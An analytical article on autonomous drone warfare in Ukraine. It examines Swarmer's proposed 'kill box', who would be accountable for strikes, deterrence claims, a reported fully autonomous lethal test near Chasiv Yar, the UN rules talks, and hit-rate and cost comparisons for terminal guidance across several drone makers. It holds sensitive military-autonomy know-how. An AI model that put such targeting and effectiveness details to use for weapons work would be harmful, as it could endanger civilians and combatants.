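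The kill box avoids part of this problem because the software doesn't have to tell a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one if the officer has already ruled out Ukrainian trucks. But if the officer is wrong, the software offers no protection, whereas a person watching the video might notice the mistake. Kupriienko told The Air Current that telling friend from foe is a "core problem" of any military engagement, with or without drones. He is right, and because of that difficulty, an officer's assurance about a distant area deserves less confidence than Kupriienko's proposal gives it.

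Human confirmation may not last. If, as Bondar explains, armies keep people in the loop because the software makes mistakes, they will have less reason to do so as it improves. Kupriienko's statements also suggest this. He ties most of his limits to what the technology can do now, and he told The Vertical Space that another group of drones might one day set a swarm's goals. The main exception is his refusal to let drones shoot people based on their uniforms, for which he gave ethical as well as safety reasons.

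### Who would answer for a mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons do. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, calls this the "accountability gap" and describes it as arguably illegal, because humanitarian law requires that individuals answer for war crimes. It also objects on moral grounds that an algorithm cannot understand the value of a human life and so should never decide who dies. Holding an officer responsible would not answer that objection, whichever officer was chosen.

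Kupriienko answers the first objection by holding the officer who defines the box responsible for all the damage inside it. This is clearer about responsibility than many proposals, and it would work well against an officer who lied or didn't check.

Holding the officer responsible works less well when the officer was careful. Suppose the area was empty and an ambulance drove in 20 minutes later, or the software struck a house outside that area. Convicting someone of a war crime usually requires showing that they meant the harm or knowingly ran the risk, and an honest officer did neither. A court would not convict the officer, even though Kupriienko would consider the officer responsible, and the engineers who wrote the software would probably face no charge either. Human confirmation reduces this problem, because someone saw the target and approved the strike, but does not remove it.

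### An "ethical Skynet" and the hope of deterrence

Kupriienko describes his aim as a "normal, ethical Skynet". He told the Ukrainian technology site DOU, as dev.ua reports, that he woke up with the idea one morning. He has three children in Kyiv and wants a system he could entrust them to without worrying that it will one day fall apart. He promised that it would never be like a frightening film in which 20 million drones fly out and recognise people's faces.

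The promise seems sincere, but he can no longer keep it since leaving the company's management. Even while he was in charge, his rule could apply only to Swarmer's product. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* considers the spread of lethal autonomous weapons inevitable because the technology is available and some users benefit from it. It divides these weapons into crude ones that are barely adequate, ones that armies can buy ready-made, and highly specialised ones. The crudest are the hardest to reconcile with an ethical Skynet, since their makers may not include any safeguards.

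Much of what Kupriienko says supports RUSI. He told Rutt that cheap computers popular with hobbyists were good enough for his drones. He also told The Vertical Space about a report that 2,500 drone manufacturers had appeared in a year, though he still had to check it. He thinks the easiest way to beat an army of drones is to take control of it and turn it on its owner. An enemy who did this could draw its own kill box.

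He hopes swarms will nevertheless make war less likely. He told The Vertical Space that if coordinated drones are ten or a hundred times more efficient, the threat alone might keep countries from fighting. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes war more likely, because the attacker loses fewer people and its leaders face less political opposition at home. Rivals of similar strength may then start small conflicts that grow into large ones, and strong countries can more easily invade weak ones.

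The second argument is stronger for a government whose main restraint is its own casualties. Kupriienko's motto, "send drone, keep humans", describes the change that worries these critics, although it is also a good reason for a country under invasion to want the technology. In the same interview he called a drone attack "virtually untrackable", because the operator may be kilometres away. This further weakens the case for deterrence, since a country cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it cannot tell who attacked it. Swarms might still deter an invasion by making it likely to fail, but only if the defender has them and the attacker has no good way to counter them.

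### The 2024 test and the Geneva decision

Someone in Ukraine may already have tried a version of the kill box against people. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a summary of that report, describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The quadcopters flew to a programmed area, then switched on an AI mode. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near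 Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, and gives the mode's name as "Terminator mode".

The account comes only from a manufacturer, and it does not connect the test with Swarmer. If it is accurate, somebody had already let drones choose human targets in a marked area by about the time Kupriienko told Rutt that a person must always confirm a strike.

Bondar said in 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force, so human confirmation was a matter of practice rather than law. Kupriienko does not discuss a treaty or ban on autonomous weapons in his long interviews, and he has no known public position on either.

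On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

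Whether a rule allows the kill box will depend on its wording. RUSI points out that the lack of an agreed definition already makes autonomous weapons hard to regulate. A rule that a person must approve each target would forbid Kupriienko's version, while one that required only human responsibility would allow it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a rule between these two, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest, including where and for how long they operate, what they may attack and whether civilians are present. The test near Chasiv Yar would break such a rule. Kupriienko's box of vehicles would come closer to meeting it, since it has a fixed boundary and an officer has to rule out civilians. But it would need a time limit, a way for someone to step in, and a narrower list of targets than every vehicle in the area.

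## Where other drone founders agree and disagree with him

Founders of other drone companies mostly start from the same premise as Kupriienko, that if each drone needs fewer people, an army short of soldiers can compensate by building more drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian who used to make pet cameras, runs The Fourth Law, which sells drones and the electronics that let them guide themselves. He said in Latent Space's podcast *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready* (2026), recorded on 10 April, that full autonomy would let a hundred times as many people use a drone, because they would not have to train as pilots. He thinks that, taken to the extreme, this means the side that can manufacture more wins. He put Ukraine's output of FPV drones in 2025 at about 4 million and said that China could make 4 billion.

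Nazar Bigun heads NORDA Dynamics in Lviv, which sells add-on AI modules for cheap drones. According to dev.ua's *The CEO of Ukrainian NORDA Dynamics*, from November 2025, he wants one pilot to run missions with 10 to 20 drones because pilots are in short supply. At the American company Shield AI, which sells reconnaissance drones and the software that flies them, production capacity was already the limit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that after trials in 2024, Ukraine ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones at a time when the company could build 120 a year.

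All these people sell autonomy, so their agreement proves little. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, which counts for more. The founders' numbers are less credible. Azhnyuk claims a ten-thousandfold gain from full autonomy by multiplying a hundred times as many users by ten times the success rate and ten times the use from each drone. A unit that already hits with more than 10% of its drones cannot improve its success rate tenfold. He also concedes that if production alone decided the war, Russia should have won by now.

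### Better guidance or a better radio

Azhnyuk ranks autonomy in five levels: terminal guidance, automatic bombing, finding targets and deciding to engage them, navigation, and take-off and landing. He treats swarming separately, as something that can be added to any level. His company began by selling terminal guidance, while Kupriienko began with swarming. Around June 2025, Kupriienko told The Vertical Space that terminal guidance was one of the technologies that had failed over the previous year.

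He blamed the engineers more than the technology, because they had paid "zero attention" to what soldiers needed. Within about half a year, he said, the army had worked out that $200 was better spent on improving the radio link. Units already rebuild most of the drones they receive in their own workshops, and they can fit a different radio without changing anything else. Terminal guidance meant retraining pilots and teaching them which angles of attack the software could handle. He considered the gain negligible, since a unit could often hit its target by boosting the antenna or finding a better place for a relay.

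Azhnyuk partly agrees. He jokes that about 200 Ukrainian companies are trying to solve terminal guidance and that his seems to be the only one that has. But he points out that jamming is only part of the problem. A drone diving towards a target can drop behind a hill or below the horizon, and the pilot then loses the picture for the last 20 to 60 metres. Software that has locked on to the target from further away keeps guiding the drone. A relay drone overhead can also restore the link, but someone has to keep it in the air.

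Some of Kupriienko's objections are weaker now, at least for this product. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that The Fourth Law's module costs under $100, half the price of his radio, and that new operators learn it in about ten seconds. CSIS found that training on such functions usually takes less than a day. The remaining dispute is therefore about how much the module improves the hit rate.

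The best-known answer comes from a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, which Breaking Defense (2025) covered on its release in March. She found that autonomous navigation, which in her usage includes terminal guidance, makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. She relies on several interviewees from different military organisations and companies who agreed on the figures. Their opinions are informed, but some of them have something to sell, and she does not describe a controlled trial.

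The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. In the same report, highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time without help, so a rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high for them. Bondar adds that the software tends to hit the tank, though not necessarily at its weakest point.

The newer figures come mostly from the seller. In April 2026 Azhnyuk said that terminal guidance alone had raised a customer's success rate from 20% to 71%, and that the zone in which the unit was almost certain to destroy a target had grown from three kilometres to ten. Earlier, the module had hit in all ten of its first trial launches, but the 412th Nemesis brigade then reported a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses. With so few flights, the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

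Hit rates also depend on what a unit counts. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of its sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming, the figure fell to between 20% and 30%. A seller could make the same module look twice as good by comparing one kind of count with the other.

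The table shows how these rates affect cost, based on a $500 drone (Azhnyuk's rough price) plus $100 for guidance or $200 for the radio.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| With guidance, Nemesis brigade | $600 | 50% | $1,200 |
| With guidance, Azhnyuk's customer | $600 | 71% | $845 |
| With better radio | $700 | Unknown | $1,200 at 58%, $845 at 83% |

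Either upgrade would pay for itself with a small improvement. The radio would need to raise the hit rate only from 20% to 28%. Kupriienko gave no hit rate for the radio, so his claim that soldiers had found the better bargain is based on what he saw them buy.

Kupriienko was probably right about the early guidance products, but the Ukrainian army has since bought a great deal of guidance technology. In 2024 Ukraine began ordering 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of that year's total. In September 2025 Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media that Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, was starting mass production of a drone with The Fourth Law's module as standard. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that by July 2026 terminal guidance had spread across short-range drones and to fixed-wing drones that were attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the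 front.

Better links also remain attractive. A fibre-optic drone came first with 99.3 points in a Pentagon trial whose results appeared in March 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet*. But Azhnyuk says demand from data centres pushed the price of the cable from $4 to $32 a kilometre within a few months. At that price, 20 kilometres costs $640, more than the drone.

A fair test would have the same crews fly four versions of one drone: ordinary, with the better radio, with guidance, and with both. The crews would draw lots to decide which version to fly on each mission, so that the best pilots and easiest targets did not all go to one version. They would count cancelled missions, and record hits and destroyed targets separately. About 95 missions with each version would usually be enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one. The result would also matter to Kupriienko,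 because Swarmer's "seek and hit" missions rely on terminal guidance too.

### What they leave to a person

Of these founders, Azhnyuk gives people the smallest role. In his description of full autonomy, a soldier marks the enemy's rough location on a phone, and the drone flies there, finds somebody, drops its bomb and returns. When a host suggested that no human had made a decision, he answered that a human had made it at launch, as with artillery, where nobody reconsiders the strike when the shell is 500 metres from its target.

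This is close to Kupriienko's kill box, but Azhnyuk does not ask an officer to vouch that the area is clear. He thinks there are virtually no civilians left near the front, and accepts that a counter-terrorist operation would be different. His comparison with artillery is incomplete, because a drone selects its target from the objects it detects, while a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it. A gunner can allow for a shell landing wide, but predicting what software will identify as an enemy is much harder.

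Kupriienko expects that in five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they will be more likely than weapons with AI to hit the wrong people. Palmer Luckey, whose American company Anduril sells autonomous weapons, made a similar argument at Pepperdine University in autumn 2024. He asked what moral high ground there was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank.

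That is a good objection to landmines, but it supports autonomous drones only if they can identify military targets reliably, and in June 2026 some could not. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes a round of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition in which drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some recommended attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, but human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

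The drones were prototypes, so the mistake does not refute a forecast for the 2030s. But it is evidence against relying on a kill box now, because the drones got both the vehicles and the boundary wrong, and a person looking at the individual targets caught the error.

Lorenz Meier, the German computer-vision researcher who runs Auterion, says that for now a commander always checks a target chosen by AI before the drone may strike. Auterion sells software and hardware that control drones. In a demonstration Bloomberg saw on a farm in Maryland, an operator picked five spots on a tank from the lead drone's video and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

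A person therefore chose the target and even the points of impact. Kupriienko would probably call this automation, since each drone had its own area to hit. Auterion's drones also coordinated to destroy three inflatable tanks in Florida, in a test with live explosives that the Pentagon publicised in January 2026. In Ukraine they still attack individually. Meier counts 6,000 autonomous strikes there, including hundreds in which software helped identify the target, but a spokesman for Ukraine's forces could not comment on this.

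Meier says the technology can already work without the commander's check. He wants Auterion to be able to supply such systems if a customer asks, and calls whether to use them a political decision that the company will stay out of. This position is convenient for Auterion. Governments should make the rules, but a company that has the product ready makes it easier for them to drop the check.

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, was much firmer. In September 2024 he told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, because Congress did not want that and neither did anyone else. Luckey's remarks a few days later showed that Tseng was too confident in claiming that no one else wanted it.

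It is harder to tell whether Oleksii Babenko, Vyriy's chief executive, agrees with Kupriienko. In a 2024 New York Times report carried by NZ Herald, one of his drones used its camera to chase him on a motorcycle until his colleagues switched off the tracking. Drones like his needed a pilot to lock on to the target. That was how Vyriy's product worked then, but it is little evidence of what Babenko would refuse to build. The makers of an automated machine gun told the same reporters that a person had to press a button before it fired, but that it would be easy to make one without the button.

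Bigun comes nearest to doubting that full autonomy belongs on the battlefield, but his doubt is about what is practical. He said it was "unfortunately" impossible to remove people completely from the first line of defence, and he hopes to reduce their part until engineers are controlling robots. He calls an autonomous swarm a "monster" that could clear an area in minutes and compares it to a nuclear weapon, but his concern is which side gets it first. He expects one side to have it within five years.

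Ukrainian soldiers had a more immediate reason for caution. They told the Times that a malfunctioning drone might hit their own forces. That fear is a strong restraint near the front but a much weaker one 35 kilometres behind Russian lines, where there may be civilians but no Ukrainian troops. A rule for those areas needs a moral or legal basis, and in these interviews the founders offer little beyond Kupriienko's objection to targeting people by their uniforms.

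### Peacetime companies and a wartime army

Kupriienko complains that most Western companies were founded in peacetime. In about 2024 he told Mind.ua that Swarmer learned more from two hours with pilots than a start-up in Santa Monica did in two years. A year later he criticised Western governments for setting up "sandboxes" for inventors that were still far from any army. He would rather governments gave the money to fighting units for experimental purchases, so that two students with a prototype would quickly meet soldiers and learn about everything else the prototype had to work with.

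He also understands why Western armies hesitate. He said that if Germany bought 10,000 FPV drones, the batteries would die within a year and the drones would fail German rules on hazardous materials. In his view, such an army can't adopt what it sees in Ukraine, and when it tries to develop something else, it doesn't know "what or what for".

The American drone maker Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed little jamming, and the drone did badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model that resists jamming. CSIS reports that Skydio has sent Ukraine about 1,000 drones. Shield AI's engineers also went into the field, where one of their drones found a Russian air-defence battery that Ukrainian rockets then struck. Western companies can evidently get combat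 feedback if they seek it, so Kupriienko's jibe about Santa Monica is less apt in 2026 than it was in 2024.

According to Azhnyuk, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, ridiculed Ukraine's drone industry as the work of housewives, with no real innovation. Babenko retorted that the drones Vyriy makes in one day could destroy all the tanks Rheinmetall makes in a year. This boast about output does not answer the charge that the industry lacks innovation.

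Kupriienko partly agrees with Rheinmetall on that charge. He said in 2025 that Ukrainian factories had improved enormously, but that most drones still ran on the same open-source or Chinese flight software. He blamed the war's urgency, which keeps the army ordering the drones it already knows. He answered "Absolutely" when one of the podcast's hosts suggested combining a base in Ukraine with Western long-term planning.
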